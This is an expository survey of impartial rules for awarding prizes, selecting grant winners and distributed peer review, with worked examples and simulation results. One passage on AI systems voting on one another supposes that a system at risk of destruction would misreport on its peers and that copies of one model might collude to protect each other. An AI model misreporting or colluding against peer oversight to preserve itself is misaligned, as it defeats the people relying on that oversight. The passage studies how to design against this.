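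### Withholding the prize or adding a winner

Impartial rules need default winners and lotteries largely because they have to choose exactly one person. Olckers and Walsh conclude from this literature that being able to vary the number of prizes is crucial.

If the organiser may withhold the prize, Holzman and Moulin's majority rule can be used without a default winner. A candidate then wins with more than half of the nominations, and otherwise nobody wins. Because each person makes one nomination, two people cannot both pass this threshold, so a candidate who has passed it cannot bring in a rival by changing their ballot. In a group of three or more, this rule meets both of Holzman and Moulin's requirements. It also needs only the vote totals, so the ballots can be secret. Its drawback is that a favourite with 49 nominations out of 100 does not win.

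An organiser can withhold the prize less often by requiring a clear lead instead of a majority. Holzman and Moulin's second rule compares each pair of candidates after removing those two candidates' ballots. Their version has a default winner. Without one, the rule gives the prize to a candidate who beats every rival in these comparisons, and to nobody if there is no such candidate. In the five-person example, C beats B by two to one after the organiser removes their nominations of each other, so C wins. A lead of two nominations is always enough. The organiser withholds the prize only if there is a tie at the top or if the leader is one nomination ahead of someone who nominated the leader. This rule still scores zero on the worst-case ratio because sometimes nobody wins, but a committee that can try again next year may find that acceptable.

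Tamura and Ohseto (2014), in *Impartial nomination correspondences*, studied rules that add a winner instead. Under plurality with runners-up, everyone who ties for the most nominations wins. If there is a single leader, a runner-up who is one nomination behind and nominated the leader also wins. This runner-up could have tied with the leader by nominating somebody else, so the rule awards the prize for the honest ballot as well. In the five-person example, B is one nomination behind C and nominated C, so both win.

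*Characterizing minimal impartial rules for awarding prizes*, a later paper, shows that this is the only minimal rule among those that are impartial, anonymous, symmetric and monotonic. A rule is minimal if no other rule with these properties always chooses from among the same winners and sometimes chooses fewer of them. The organiser has to keep a spare prize ready, but will need it only when the result is close.

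A second prize also makes lotteries unnecessary when people may nominate as many others as they like. Bjelde and colleagues (2017) fix an order in advance, run the permutation mechanism once forwards and once backwards, and reward both winners. Each of the favourite's nominators comes before the favourite in one of the two directions, so the winners together have at least as many nominations as the favourite.

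Alon and colleagues observe that the organiser could also remove any reason to lie about who deserves to win by paying every loser as much as winning is worth. The organiser could save money by paying only losers who would have won by lying. But if everybody nominates everybody else, that still means paying every loser, and they say that no truthful payment scheme can do better.

### Counting missing votes

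The approximation ratio is the same whether the winner has one nomination and the favourite has two, or the winner has 50 and the favourite has 100. Many organisers would regard the first result as a near tie and the second as a serious mistake. Additive guarantees instead limit how many fewer nominations the winner has, on average, than the favourite.

*Impartial Selection with Additive Approximation Guarantees* (2019) is a study of this gap. It notes that the slicing mechanism keeps the gap to the order of $n^{8/9}$ in a group of $n$ people, meaning that the gap never exceeds some constant times that number. Later rules do better. Cembrano and colleagues summarise the best results in their 2023 paper:

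| Nominations per person | Gap with a lottery | Gap without chance |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | order of $\sqrt{n}$ | order of $\sqrt{n}$ |
| Any number | order of $n^{2/3}(\ln n)^{1/3}$ | up to $n-1$ |

When each candidate makes one nomination, a deterministic rule can therefore keep the gap small relative to a large group, even though its worst-case ratio is close to zero. The two results are compatible because the ratio is lowest when no candidate has much support. If a tenth of a very large group backs the favourite, a gap of the order of $\sqrt{n}$ is a small fraction of that support. But if candidates can make any number of nominations, a deterministic rule may choose a candidate with no support over one whom everyone else nominated.

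The 2019 study also examined rules that draw a sample of voters and choose the winner from the sample's nominees. If the sample is not random, such a rule can leave a gap of $n-2$, almost the worst possible. With a random sample, the gap can still be on the order of $\sqrt{n}$, so no rule of this kind can improve much on the lottery in which each voter makes one nomination.

### Starting from an outside prediction

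An organiser often has some idea of who has the most nominations before counting the ballots. *Impartial Selection with Predictions* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2025) gives the rule a prediction of that candidate, perhaps from an expert or a language model that does not vote. A rule is $\alpha$-consistent if it achieves a ratio of at least $\alpha$ whenever the prediction is correct, and $\beta$-robust if it achieves at least $\beta$ however wrong the prediction is. Always choosing the predicted winner is 1-consistent but only 0-robust.

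When people may nominate any number of others or abstain, every gain in consistency beyond 1/2 requires an equal loss of robustness. To see why, suppose that in the two-candidate example A and B nominate each other and the prediction is A. If A withdraws the nomination of B, the prediction is correct, so A must win with probability at least $\alpha$. If B instead withdraws the nomination of A, the prediction is wrong, so B must win with probability at least $\beta$. Neither can change their own chance of winning by withdrawing a nomination, so both must already have these chances when they nominate each other, and so $\alpha+\beta$ cannot exceed 1.

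Cembrano and colleagues reach this limit by moving the predicted winner towards the end of the permutation mechanism's order. Everyone else gets a random position between 0 and 1, and the predicted winner gets a fixed position $\rho$ of at least 1/2. Each of the predicted winner's nominators comes before the predicted winner with probability $\rho$, which makes the rule $\rho$-consistent. But if the true favourite's only nomination is from the predicted winner, that nomination counts with probability $1-\rho$, so the rule is only $(1-\rho)$-robust.

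Choosing the predicted winner with probability $\rho$, and otherwise running the ordinary permutation mechanism, would give the same two guarantees, but it would often reject a candidate whom everybody else nominated if another candidate was predicted to win. The rule with the fixed position almost always elects such a candidate in a large group. It also works well when the prediction is nearly right. If $\rho$ is 0.9 and the predicted winner has 80 nominations against the favourite's 100, the elected candidate has at least 72 nominations on average.

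Using a prediction sacrifices much less robustness when everyone nominates exactly one person. Putting the predicted winner last then gives a consistency of 1 and a robustness of 1/2, whereas the ordinary permutation mechanism gives 2/3 for both. The rule counts every nomination that the predicted winner receives and ignores only the one they make. An organiser can also choose between the two rules by lottery, in which case each extra percentage point of consistency lowers robustness by half a point. No impartial rule can combine perfect consistency with a robustness above 1/2. These results require a prediction that the candidates' ballots cannot influence, since otherwise candidates could affect their own chances through it.

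This work is partly motivated by AI systems that vote on one another. Cembrano and colleagues cite proposals to combine several answers from language models by majority vote, and to destroy AI systems that other AI systems perceive as unaligned with human ethics. They consider it naive to expect a system at risk of destruction to report honestly on the others. They compare such a system to an Athenian who feared exile and so voted to expel whoever else looked likely to receive many votes.

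An impartial rule would remove that motive, but a guarantee of 1/2 is less reassuring when the "prize" is destruction. If one system in a group faces a single accusation, the permutation mechanism selects it half the time and otherwise selects a system that nobody accused. A threshold rule that can select nobody would probably suit this application better. Impartiality also protects only against a system that cares about its own survival, and copies of one model might want to save one another. Alon and colleagues proved that if even pairs of candidates can lie together, no lottery that removes their incentive to do so can guarantee much more than picking a winner at random.

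## Choosing several winners from a pool of applicants

A funding body with 130 proposals and money for 30 has to choose a group of winners, and its applicants can't each read the other 129 proposals. Suppose each of $n$ applicants reviews $m$ others and receives $m$ reviews, and the organiser wants $k$ winners. The obvious rule, plain scoring, adds up each applicant's scores and picks the $k$ highest totals, but applicants just below the cut can gain by scoring rivals lower than they deserve.

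### Why many winners make impartiality cheaper

To choose $k$ winners, Alon and colleagues split the applicants at random into $\ell$ groups and pick $k/\ell$ winners from each, counting only nominations from other groups. This partition mechanism loses accuracy because it ignores nominations within a group, about one in $\ell$ of the total, and rejects strong applicants when too many of them land in the same group.

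With ten winners and two groups, half of the nominations don't count, and on average 12 per cent of the ten best applicants miss out because their group has more than five of them. With 1,000 winners and ten groups, these losses fall to about 10 and 4 per cent. As the number of winners grows, chance spreads the best applicants proportionally more evenly across the groups, so the organiser can use more groups. For $k$ winners, using about $k^{1/3}$ groups roughly balances the two losses, and both then shrink in proportion to $1/k^{1/3}$. Alon and colleagues' rule is therefore almost optimal when there are many winners, as Bjelde, Fischer and Klimm (2017) note in *Impartial Selection and the Power of Up to Two Choices*.

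Alon and colleagues proved that a deterministic impartial rule that always picks exactly $k$ people must sometimes pick only people without nominations while somebody else has one. This holds for every $k$ smaller than $n$, so picking more winners does not solve the problem, even when only one person is left out.

To see why, take three people, A, B and C, and two prizes. If nobody nominates anyone, one person has to lose, say C. Now suppose that only A nominates C. C should win, and A still wins because A's ballot can't affect whether A wins, so B loses. By the same reasoning, A loses if only B nominates C. Finally, suppose that both nominate C. Only A's ballot has changed from the case where B alone nominated C, so A still loses. Likewise, only B's ballot has changed from the case where A alone nominated C, so B still loses. C is then the only winner, but the rule has to pick two.

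The contradiction disappears if the rule may award one prize instead of two. Bjelde and colleagues measured how much this flexibility helps by comparing the winners' combined nominations with those of the $k$ most nominated people. For two prizes, the best possible guarantees are:

| | Exactly two winners | Two winners or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Without chance | 0 | 1/2 |
| With a lottery | between 7/12 and 2/3 | between 2/3 and 3/4 |

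The deterministic guarantee of 1/2 comes from running the permutation mechanism forwards and backwards. For larger $k$, no deterministic rule can guarantee more than $(k-1)/k$. Suppose $k+1$ people nominate one another in a circle, so at least one must lose. If that person withdraws their nomination, they still lose, so the rule picks at most $k-1$ of the $k$ people who still have a nomination. A fixed order has only two directions, so the best deterministic guarantee known for more than two winners is only $1/k$.

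Bjelde and colleagues also designed a lottery that always picks exactly $k$ winners. It splits the applicants into $k$ random groups and picks one winner from each. Its guarantee rises from 7/12 for two winners to about 0.63 as $k$ grows. The guarantee gets no higher because about 37 per cent of the groups contain none of the top $k$ applicants. Alon and colleagues avoid this problem by using fewer, larger groups.

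*Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (Aziz, Lev and colleagues, 2016) shows that an organiser can't choose several winners just by repeating a single-prize lottery, because people could then gain by lying. Suppose that three people each divide one point between the other two, and the organiser draws two different winners, one after the other, with chances proportional to their points. If everybody divides their point equally, each person wins with probability 2/3. If one of them lies and gives the whole point to a single rival, that rival is more likely to win the first draw and so be excluded from the second, and the liar's chance of winning rises to 11/15.

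### Credible Subset

Kurokawa and colleagues' Credible Subset (2015) makes sabotage useless by giving applicants who could gain from it the same chance as those they might displace. The organiser finds the $k$ applicants with the highest scores, then adds everyone who would have reached the top $k$ by giving no points to anyone else. This adds at most $m$ people, because each applicant scores only $m$ others.

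If the organiser adds $p$ people, the rule awards prizes with probability $(k+p)/(k+m)$, to $k$ people drawn at random from the enlarged pool. Otherwise nobody wins. Each person in the pool therefore wins with probability

$$\frac{k+p}{k+m}\cdot\frac{k}{k+p}=\frac{k}{k+m}.$$

Applicants can't change this number. They also can't get into the pool by changing the scores they give, because an applicant belongs to it exactly when they would be in the top $k$ after the organiser deleted all the scores they gave.

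With 30 winners and nine reviews each, everyone in the pool wins with probability 30/39, or 77 per cent. Even an applicant whom every reviewer considers the best therefore fails 23 per cent of the time. The chance that nobody wins is $(m-p)/(k+m)$, which is also 23 per cent if no one could have sneaked in. Extra reviews can make an empty result more likely, even though they should make a selection more accurate.

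The organiser can't draw again after an empty result, because each person's chance would then be $k/(k+p)$, and applicants could raise it by lying to reduce $p$. Aziz and colleagues found that Credible Subset performs about as well as plain scoring when it does select people, but they considered the empty results unacceptable in practice.

### Dollar Partition and Exact Dollar Partition

A partition mechanism with fixed quotas does badly when most of the best applicants fall into one group. Dollar Partition, from Aziz, Lev and colleagues' *Strategyproof Peer Selection*, lets applicants in the other groups decide how many places each group deserves. It adapts de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman's 2008 rule for dividing a surplus among partners.

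The organiser divides the applicants into groups of nearly equal size, and each applicant grades $m$ people from other groups. The organiser then rescales the grades each applicant gives so that they add up to one point. If a group receives a fraction $x$ of all the points, its quota is $kx$ places, which go to its members with the most points.

The rule is impartial because every applicant gives exactly one point to other groups and none to their own. However applicants divide that point, they can't change their own group's total or the order of the people within it. Members of one group can't help one another by lying together, so the organiser can put people with conflicts of interest in the same group. A judge of language models who has a stake in one of them could likewise be placed in that model's group, provided the organiser knows about the stake.

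Quotas are rarely whole numbers. Dollar Partition rounds them all up, so with $\ell$ groups it may pick up to $k+\ell-1$ winners. Exact Dollar Partition instead uses a lottery to round some quotas up and others down, so the total is always $k$. A quota of 1.22 becomes two places with probability 0.22 and one place otherwise.

In an example by Aziz and colleagues, eight applicants in four groups compete for five places, and each of them grades two others. C gives A 83 marks and G 42, which the organiser rescales to 0.66 and 0.34 of a point. After all the reviews, the points are:

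| Group | Points of its members | Group total | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 0.98, B 0.97 | 1.95 | 1.22 |
| 2 | C 1.45, D 0.50 | 1.95 | 1.22 |
| 3 | E 0.55, F 1.08 | 1.63 | 1.02 |
| 4 | G 0.84, H 1.64 | 2.47 | 1.55 |

Each group's quota is its total divided by eight and multiplied by five. Every group is guaranteed one place, so A, C, F and H win. The fifth place goes to group 4 with probability 0.55, to groups 1 and 2 with probability 0.22 each, and to group 3 with probability 0.02.

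A gave a whole point to H and nothing to D. If A had done the reverse, group 2's quota would have risen to 1.84 and group 4's would have fallen to 0.92, but group 1's would have stayed at 1.22. The example also shows a drawback of impartiality, which is that an applicant with a higher score can have a lower chance of winning. B has the fifth-highest score but wins only 22 per cent of the time, about as often as D, who has barely half as many points. G has fewer points than B but wins 55 per cent of the time because H's popularity raises the quota of the group that G and H share.

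The organiser can't replace the lottery with a rounding rule that doesn't use chance. The members of a group can change the other groups' quotas without changing their own, so an impartial rule of this kind would always have to round a given quota the same way for that group. If there are at least three groups, the rule must round a quota of 1.5 in the same direction for at least two of them. When those two groups have quotas of 1.5 and all the others have whole numbers, the rule would award one place too many or too few.

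#### When the best applicants share a group

Aziz and colleagues also give an example with 18 applicants, six places and three groups of six. The best applicants are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the first group and 7 and 8 in the second. The twelve reviewers outside the first group divide their points among 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first group's six reviewers give all their points to the second group, slightly more to 7 and 8 than to the others, so the third group gets no points.

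With fixed quotas, each group gets two places. Applicants 3 and 4 lose, while 13 and 14 from the third group win without receiving any points. Under Exact Dollar Partition, the first group has 12 of the 18 points and so gets four places. The second gets two and the third gets none, so the six best applicants win.

Using the reviews to form evenly matched groups would lose impartiality, because applicants could then influence which group they join. Flexible quotas can also go wrong when one outstanding applicant is in an otherwise weak group. Outsiders may give that applicant so many points that the group earns places for its weakest members too. Limiting how many points a reviewer can give to one person reduces this risk. Aziz and colleagues note that their example of this failure does not work with Borda scores, which set such a limit.

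### PeerNomination

PeerNomination, which Mattei, Turrini and Zhydkov (2020) introduced in *PEERNOMINATION*, needs no groups because it judges every applicant separately. If 30 of 130 applicants should win, a reviewer who sees nine of them can expect about two winners among them. The exact nomination quota is

$$\frac{k}{n}\,m=\frac{30}{130}\cdot 9\approx 2.08.$$

Each reviewer therefore nominates their top two applicants, and nominates the third with probability 0.08. An applicant wins if at least five of their nine reviewers nominate them. When the number of reviewers is even, half is enough. An applicant's own reviews affect only other people's chances, and because the number of winners has no limit, rejecting someone else never frees a place.

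For the same reason, the number of winners varies. Suppose that three applicants compete for one place, each reviews the other two, and each is ranked first by one reviewer and second by the other. The quota is 2/3, so each first-place ranking becomes a nomination with probability 2/3, and one nomination is enough to win. The probability that all three win is 8/27, and the probability that nobody wins is 1/27.

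PeerNomination works better with larger pools. In the example with 130 applicants, accurate reviewers would produce slightly more than 27 winners on average, and raising the quota by 0.13 brings this close to 30. The organiser must choose the adjustment before seeing the reviews. Otherwise, applicants could lie to make the pool of winners look too small, so that the organiser would raise everyone's quota, including their own reviewers'. The adjustment also assumes fairly accurate reviews, without which PeerNomination cannot guarantee even the average number of winners.

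In *Peer Selection with Noisy Assessments*, Lev, Mattei and colleagues (2021) extended the rule to give unreliable reviewers less influence. Their version compares each reviewer's nominations with those of others who reviewed the same applicants, and reduces the weight of reviewers who often disagree with them.

Weighting reviews by how reliable each reviewer seems gives applicants a new way to cheat if it is done carelessly. Suppose that Ann reviews Bob harshly, and both of them review Carol. Bob can contradict Ann about Carol to make Ann look unreliable, which reduces the weight of her review of him. Lev and colleagues prevent this by dividing the applicants into two halves and having each person review only people in the other half. If Ann reviews Bob, they are in different halves and so never review the same person.

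### What the simulations measured

Researchers have compared these rules mainly on simulated reviews, where they know the true order of the applicants. They usually generate the reviews with a Mallows model, in which the probability of a ranking $R'$ falls with its distance from the true ranking $R$:

$$\Pr(R') \propto \varphi^{\,d(R,R')}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders. At $\varphi=0$ every reviewer is correct, and at $\varphi=1$ every ranking is equally likely. The main settings were as follows, with the first two taken from a US National Science Foundation pilot in which applicants reviewed one another:

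| Rule | Applicants | Reviews each | Winners sought | Noise $\varphi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Partition | 130 | 10 or 15 | 25 | 0.1 |
| Exact Dollar Partition | 130 | 5 to 15 | 15 to 35 | 0 to 0.5 |
| PeerNomination | 120 | 5 to 11 | 15 to 35 | 0.5 |
| Weighted PeerNomination | 200 | 7 | 40 | mixed |

In the first simulation, plain scoring selected all of the best 11 applicants in every run. Dollar Partition selected at least ten of them, and a partition with fixed quotas selected at least nine. Of the best 26, Dollar Partition selected at least 20 and the fixed quotas at least 17. Aziz and colleagues let every rule pick as many winners as Dollar Partition did, so its advantage over fixed quotas did not come from picking more winners.

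Exact Dollar Partition selected applicants nearly as well as plain scoring. With 30 winners, it picked about one more applicant from outside the top group than plain scoring did on average, and two more in the worst case. Fixed quotas picked roughly one more such applicant on average than Exact Dollar Partition.

PeerNomination found more of the true top $k$ than Exact Dollar Partition, except when each applicant received only five reviews. Its advantage remained when Mattei and colleagues made both rules pick the same number of winners. With nine reviews per applicant, it approached the accuracy of plain scoring. For 120 applicants, 25 places and eight reviews per applicant, Mattei and colleagues calculated that PeerNomination can find around 80 per cent of the true top 25 while admitting very few others.

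These results are weak evidence about careless or confused reviewers, because a Mallows model with $\varphi=0.5$ adds little noise to the rankings. A reviewer swaps adjacent applicants in the true order a third of the time, but swaps applicants 13 places apart less than once in a thousand times. Someone who reviews nine of 130 applicants mostly sees people that far apart. Much of the remaining error therefore comes from seeing so few applicants, which may be why Aziz and colleagues found that changing $\varphi$ hardly mattered until it reached about 0.95.

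Lev and colleagues used much noisier reviewers. When 90 per cent of reviewers were fairly accurate and the rest ranked at random, weighting made almost no difference, but it helped more as random reviewers became more common. In another test, some reviewers tended to reverse the true order. Even when these reviewers made up half of the pool, the best weighting scheme found more than 40 per cent of the true top 40, twice what a random draw would find. Lev and colleagues put the maximum at 50 per cent, because with equal numbers on both sides, the reviews don't show which end of the ranking is the top. A reviewer who lies about only one or two rivals would probably be harder to detect than one who reverses the whole ranking.

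None of the comparisons includes applicants who manipulate plain scoring to get in, so they leave out the benefit of preventing manipulation. For the pool of 130 with 30 places, Exact Dollar Partition selects about one fewer deserving winner than plain scoring without manipulation. It would therefore be the better choice if sabotage made plain scoring miss more than one additional deserving winner.

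### Ranking everybody

Sometimes an organiser needs a full ranking, for instance to draw up a priority list for promotions. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2023) proved in *Impartial Rank Aggregation* that impartiality then conflicts with unanimity, the requirement that if everyone ranks one person above another, that person also places higher in the final ranking.

The conflict arises even with two people. Suppose Ann and Bob each rank the other first. If Ann had ranked herself first, both ballots would have put her first, so she would have come first. Her ballot can't affect her position, so she must come first anyway. By the same argument, Bob must also come first, which is impossible.

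With five or more people, an impartial rule can at least reproduce the ballots' ranking when all the ballots are identical. Cembrano and colleagues' construction uses the ballots of only three people. Any two of them determine the third's position, and all three determine everybody else's. With four or more people, a different rule can place anyone in any position and never moves people down because a voter has moved them up. It uses only whether each voter ranks one particular colleague above themselves. Nobody knows whether an impartial rule can produce every possible ranking and also never move people down because a voter has moved them up.

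These constructions show which properties are compatible, but they use little of what voters know and have no limit on their error. Kahng and colleagues (2018) instead designed a randomised method that imitates a chosen ranking rule, such as the Borda count. Cembrano and colleagues say its guarantee holds with high probability and for one measure of closeness, so an occasional random draw may still give a poor ranking.

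Under an impartial ranking rule, voters can't change their own position, but they may be able to change who finishes above them. A voter in fifth place, for example, might push a rival from third to sixth and move someone else up. A stricter form of impartiality prevents this by ensuring that a voter's ballot can't affect whether they rank above or below any other person. But under any rule that satisfies it, some people can't reach certain positions, whatever the ballots.

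## Telescope time and research grants ranked by the applicants

Impartial rules prevent applicants from affecting their own chances through their reviews. In *Telescope time without tears* (2009), Merrifield, an astronomer, and Saari, a mathematician who studies voting, instead proposed giving applicants a better chance if they review well. Merrifield had three weeks to assess 113 proposals for the European Southern Observatory and wanted to share this work among all the applicants.

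In their scheme, each applicant receives a few rival proposals from the same subfield and ranks them in the order they expect the community to choose, which may differ from their own preference. Anyone who fails to do this is disqualified. The organiser combines the rankings using a Borda count. Applicants whose rankings agree with the combined one then move up a few places, and those whose rankings clash with it can move down.

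Reviewers can affect their own ranking through both their rivals' scores and the bonus, so this rule is not impartial. Olckers and Walsh class it as a reward for consensus. The bonus is meant to deter sabotage, because a reviewer who marks down a good rival will disagree with the other reviewers.

Merrifield and Saari tried the scheme on 100 simulated applicants who couldn't tell apart proposals within ten places of each other. With eight reviews per applicant, the error in the combined ranking was about as large as this uncertainty. They then had 10 per cent of the reviewers rank at random and 5 per cent reverse the true order. The agreement scores separated the reversers from the competent reviewers fairly easily. But reversal is a crude way to lie, and almost no student in the ranking game described earlier still used it by the fourth round.

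### The National Science Foundation's bonus

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) tried the scheme on proposals submitted to its Sensors and Sensing Systems programme for the 1 October 2013 deadline. According to its *Information to Principal Investigators (PIs) Planning to Submit Proposals*, NSF planned to sort the proposals into groups of about 25 to 40 and give each applicant seven to review within 30 days. A programme director would make the final decisions, using the rankings as advice.

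To calculate the bonus, NSF takes each proposal in the reviewer's pile and counts how many places separate its position in the reviewer's ranking from its position among the same proposals in the combined ranking. The sum of these differences is $Q$. It is zero for perfect agreement and reaches its maximum, $Q_{\max}$, when the reviewer reverses the order. The bonus is

$$B = 2a\,\frac{Q_{\max}-Q}{Q_{\max}},$$

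where $a$ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores in the group divided by the number of proposals. Since $a$ is roughly the average distance between neighbours in the ranking, perfect agreement is worth about two places. In NSF's example, the combined order is A, B, C, D, E, F, G and a reviewer submits D, A, E, G, F, B, C. This gives a $Q$ of 18 out of a possible 24, so the reviewer earns a quarter of the full bonus, or about half a place.

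A smaller example shows what such a bonus can and can't prevent. In a group of 24, each applicant ranks four others' proposals, giving them 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, so a proposal's total can range from 0 to 12. The best has 12 and the worst has 0, which makes $a$ half a point and the full bonus one point. Bob holds the last funded place with 8 points, Ann is next with 7, and nobody else below Bob has more than 6. Ann has to rank the proposals of Kim (11 points), Bob, Dan (4) and Eve (1), and she honestly ranks them in that order. Suppose, for simplicity, that everybody except Ann earns the full bonus.

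| Ann's ranking | Bob's points | Bob with bonus | Ann's bonus | Ann with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: Kim, Bob, Dan, Eve | 8 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Reversed: Eve, Dan, Bob, Kim | 7 | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| Bob last: Kim, Dan, Eve, Bob | 6 | 7 | 0.5 | 7.5 |

Without the bonus, Ann could have drawn level with Bob by reversing her ranking. With the bonus, reversing it leaves her one point behind him, the same gap as if she ranked honestly, and lowers her score towards those of the other applicants. But if she moves only Bob to the bottom, he loses two points, she loses half a point, and she gets the grant.

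This lie works because moving a rival down one place takes one point from the rival but adds only 2 to $Q$. In Ann's group, she loses a quarter of a point by doing this. In an NSF group of 25 with seven reviews each, she would lose at most 0.28 points, provided the order of the combined ranking stays the same. If the rival drops in that ranking too, Ann's lie looks more accurate and she loses even less.

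The bonus does outweigh the gain from this lie if Ann has another close competitor whose proposal she didn't receive. Suppose that competitor, Carol, also has 7 points. Her bonus takes her to 8, so if Ann lies about Bob and ends up with 7.5, Carol gets the grant. A bonus worth more than four places would also protect Bob, but then skill at reviewing would decide more of the grants.

Before the pilot, Naghizadeh and Liu (2013), in *Incentives, Quality, and Risks*, simulated NSF's rules with 25 applicants, seven reviews each and funding for 15 per cent. In the simulation, an applicant just below the cut reversed the ranking while everyone else ranked accurately. Doing so raised the applicant's chance of funding by as much as 30 percentage points without the bonus, but lowered it by about 8 points with the bonus.

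They also found a problem that NSF had overlooked. NSF expected that if everybody reviewed well, all proposals would move up equally and keep their order. In the simulation, the bonus shifted some applicants' chances by about 4 points even when every reviewer was honest and accurate. An average proposal that happens to land in several piles of weak proposals comes first in each and ends up too high in the combined ranking. A reviewer who correctly places it below better proposals then loses part of the bonus.

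Naghizadeh and Liu thought this was worth accepting to prevent reversed rankings. They did not claim that honesty was the best strategy, and they warned that other lies might hurt competitors while still earning some bonus, as Ann's second lie does. A newsletter from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) therefore overstates the incentive's effect with the claim that it "essentially removes" the reason to bias a review.

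Little is known about how the pilot's applicants behaved. According to *A radical change in peer review*, a summary of a 2014 report in Science, the pilot saved NSF time and money, the reviews seemed comparable in quality to those from its usual process, and officials were considering whether to extend it. These findings don't show how often applicants marked down their rivals. The US National Institute of Food and Agriculture ran a similar pilot in 2016 but did not publish the results, as *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020) notes.

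### Two applicants who help each other

Even two colluding applicants can greatly change the chance that a proposal is funded. In one of Naghizadeh and Liu's simulations, the applicant with the eighth-best of 25 proposals is assigned an ally's proposal, the sixth-best, to review, puts it first and reverses the order of the rest. This raises the ally's chance of funding by close to 30 percentage points and lowers the liar's own by about 0.3 points. The liar had little chance of funding anyway, so the threat of losing a bonus hardly matters.

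The two applicants can't be sure that NSF will assign one the other's proposal. With 25 applicants and no conflicts of interest, the probability is 7 in 24, or 29 per cent. But somebody could submit a weak proposal, or ask a friend to, just to get another chance to review a particular proposal. Two applicants can also agree in advance that each will rank the other first if assigned the other's proposal, and rank everything else honestly. Naghizadeh and Liu found that this also benefited applicants, though those who were already likely to win gained less.

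NSF made such deals easier by sending applicants the names of everyone in their group so that they could declare conflicts of interest. Naghizadeh and Liu suggest collecting these declarations before anyone sees the list, and never letting two applicants review each other. The second measure prevents an immediate exchange of favours, but not a favour that the ally repays in a later round. They also suggest that a panel of experts could check the top proposals at the end. The panel would have to find undeserving proposals among them, which is easier than finding deserving ones that a rival has pushed out.

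### Paying reviewers to guess the common view

A reviewer loses as much of the bonus for an honest minority opinion as for sabotage. Suppose a reviewer thinks the best of seven proposals is the one that everybody else ranks last. If the reviewer ranks it first, $Q$ is 12 and the reviewer loses half of the bonus, the same as for moving the group's favourite to the bottom to help their own proposal. A scheme that paid annotators of preference data for agreeing with the majority would have the same weakness.

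Merrifield and Saari thought the greatest potential problem with their scheme was "conservative mediocrity". A reviewer who likes a risky proposal but expects the others to dislike it does better by ranking it low. Applicants who foresee this will write safer proposals. Critics of the NSF pilot compared it to Keynes's beauty contest, in which people win by guessing which faces the other judges will choose. NSF did tell applicants to rank proposals as the group would.

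Merrifield and Saari reply that the organiser can tell all reviewers to favour exciting, speculative work. If reviewers expect one another to follow this instruction, they can match the consensus by supporting such work. This seems right when most reviewers would recognise the same proposals as exciting. But the instruction does not help a proposal whose promise only two of its seven reviewers can see, and some of the best risky ideas are presumably in that position.

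Naghizadeh and Liu showed that divisive proposals can suffer even when reviewers report honest opinions. In their simulation, reviewers misjudge ordinary proposals by a few places at random, but half of them overrate the divisive one by about five places and half underrate it by as much. If the divisive proposal is among the best, its enthusiasts can hardly raise it further, while its critics pull it down. A mediocre one gains because it had little chance to begin with and its enthusiasts lift it. They attribute this to how the points add up, so abolishing the bonus would not be enough to solve the problem.

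The bonus is also unfair to people who review a divisive proposal, because they lose points for disagreeing with one another. Naghizadeh and Liu suggest having the reviewers discuss proposals with widely scattered ranks, or having a separate panel judge them. They also suggest rewarding good reviewers with something other than a better chance of funding, such as fewer reviews next time. This would stop poor reviewers from losing grants, but an organiser would have to work out how much applicants value the reward. Other payment rules, including the one that researchers tried with entrepreneurs in Maharashtra, are designed to avoid rewarding mere agreement.

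*Impartial Peer Review*, in which Kurokawa and colleagues presented Credible Subset, describes a lively debate among researchers about the pilot. Most praised NSF for trying something ambitious but had serious concerns about the mechanism.

### Observatories that let applicants decide

In 2014 the Gemini Observatory invited Canadian applicants who had just submitted proposals to join a trial comparing applicants' reviews with those of its usual committee. *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014) reports some correlation between the applicants' ranking and the committee's grades, with agreement about the weakest proposals. The applicants whose proposals the committee rated highest did not take part, so the trial could not show whether applicants would rate the best proposals fairly. Some who declined said they expected to get top-priority time anyway. Gemini later used applicants'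 reviews in its Fast Turnaround programme, which can allocate at most 10 per cent of the observatory's time.

The Atacama Large Millimeter/submillimeter Array (ALMA), a radio observatory in Chile, has gone much further. In 2021 it began letting applicants rank most of its proposals, and from 2022 nearly all except the largest programmes. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) analyses five annual cycles, with 8,086 proposals and 80,814 reviews, and compares them with eight earlier cycles in which expert panels decided.

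For each proposal submitted to ALMA, one member of the team must rank ten other proposals, or ALMA rejects the team's own. Reviewers can then read one another's anonymous comments and revise their rankings, but they changed only 6.5 per cent of the ranks. ALMA has adopted Merrifield and Saari's division of labour, but apparently not the bonus for agreement that was meant to keep reviewers honest. Carpenter and Corvillón describe no such bonus, and ALMA calculates the final ranking from the reviewers' ranks.

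Applicants disagreed about as much as panel members had before meeting to discuss the proposals:

| Reviewers | Typical spread of a proposal's ranks, in places out of ten | Pairs of proposals that two reviewers put in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2.63 | 56–57% |
| Panels before discussion | 2.59 | 56–57% |
| Panels after discussion | 2.40 | 63–71% |

Carpenter and Corvillón obtained the panels' spreads by simulating rankings of ten proposals from the panels' scores. Random rankings would agree on the order of half of the pairs, so even experts who have not talked to one another agree only slightly more often than chance. About 26 per cent of the proposals that applicants reviewed were ranked first by one applicant and last by another.

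The written reviews were mostly good. *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (Donovan Meyer, Corvillón and colleagues, 2022) reports that applicants rated 73 per cent of the comments they received in the first cycle as helpful. Applicants tended to prefer comments that came with a good rank, so in 2025 ALMA instead asked reviewers to judge one another's comments without seeing the ranks. They rated 54 per cent as high quality, 36 per cent as adequate and 10 per cent as low quality.

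*Should grant applicants judge competitors' proposals?*, a Science article on two more trials of this kind of review, mentions the worry that some applicants may lack expertise. At ALMA, reviewers who said they knew little about a topic wrote comments that their peers rated about as highly as those of specialists. This is reassuring about the feedback, but a reviewer can write clear and constructive comments and still rank proposals poorly.

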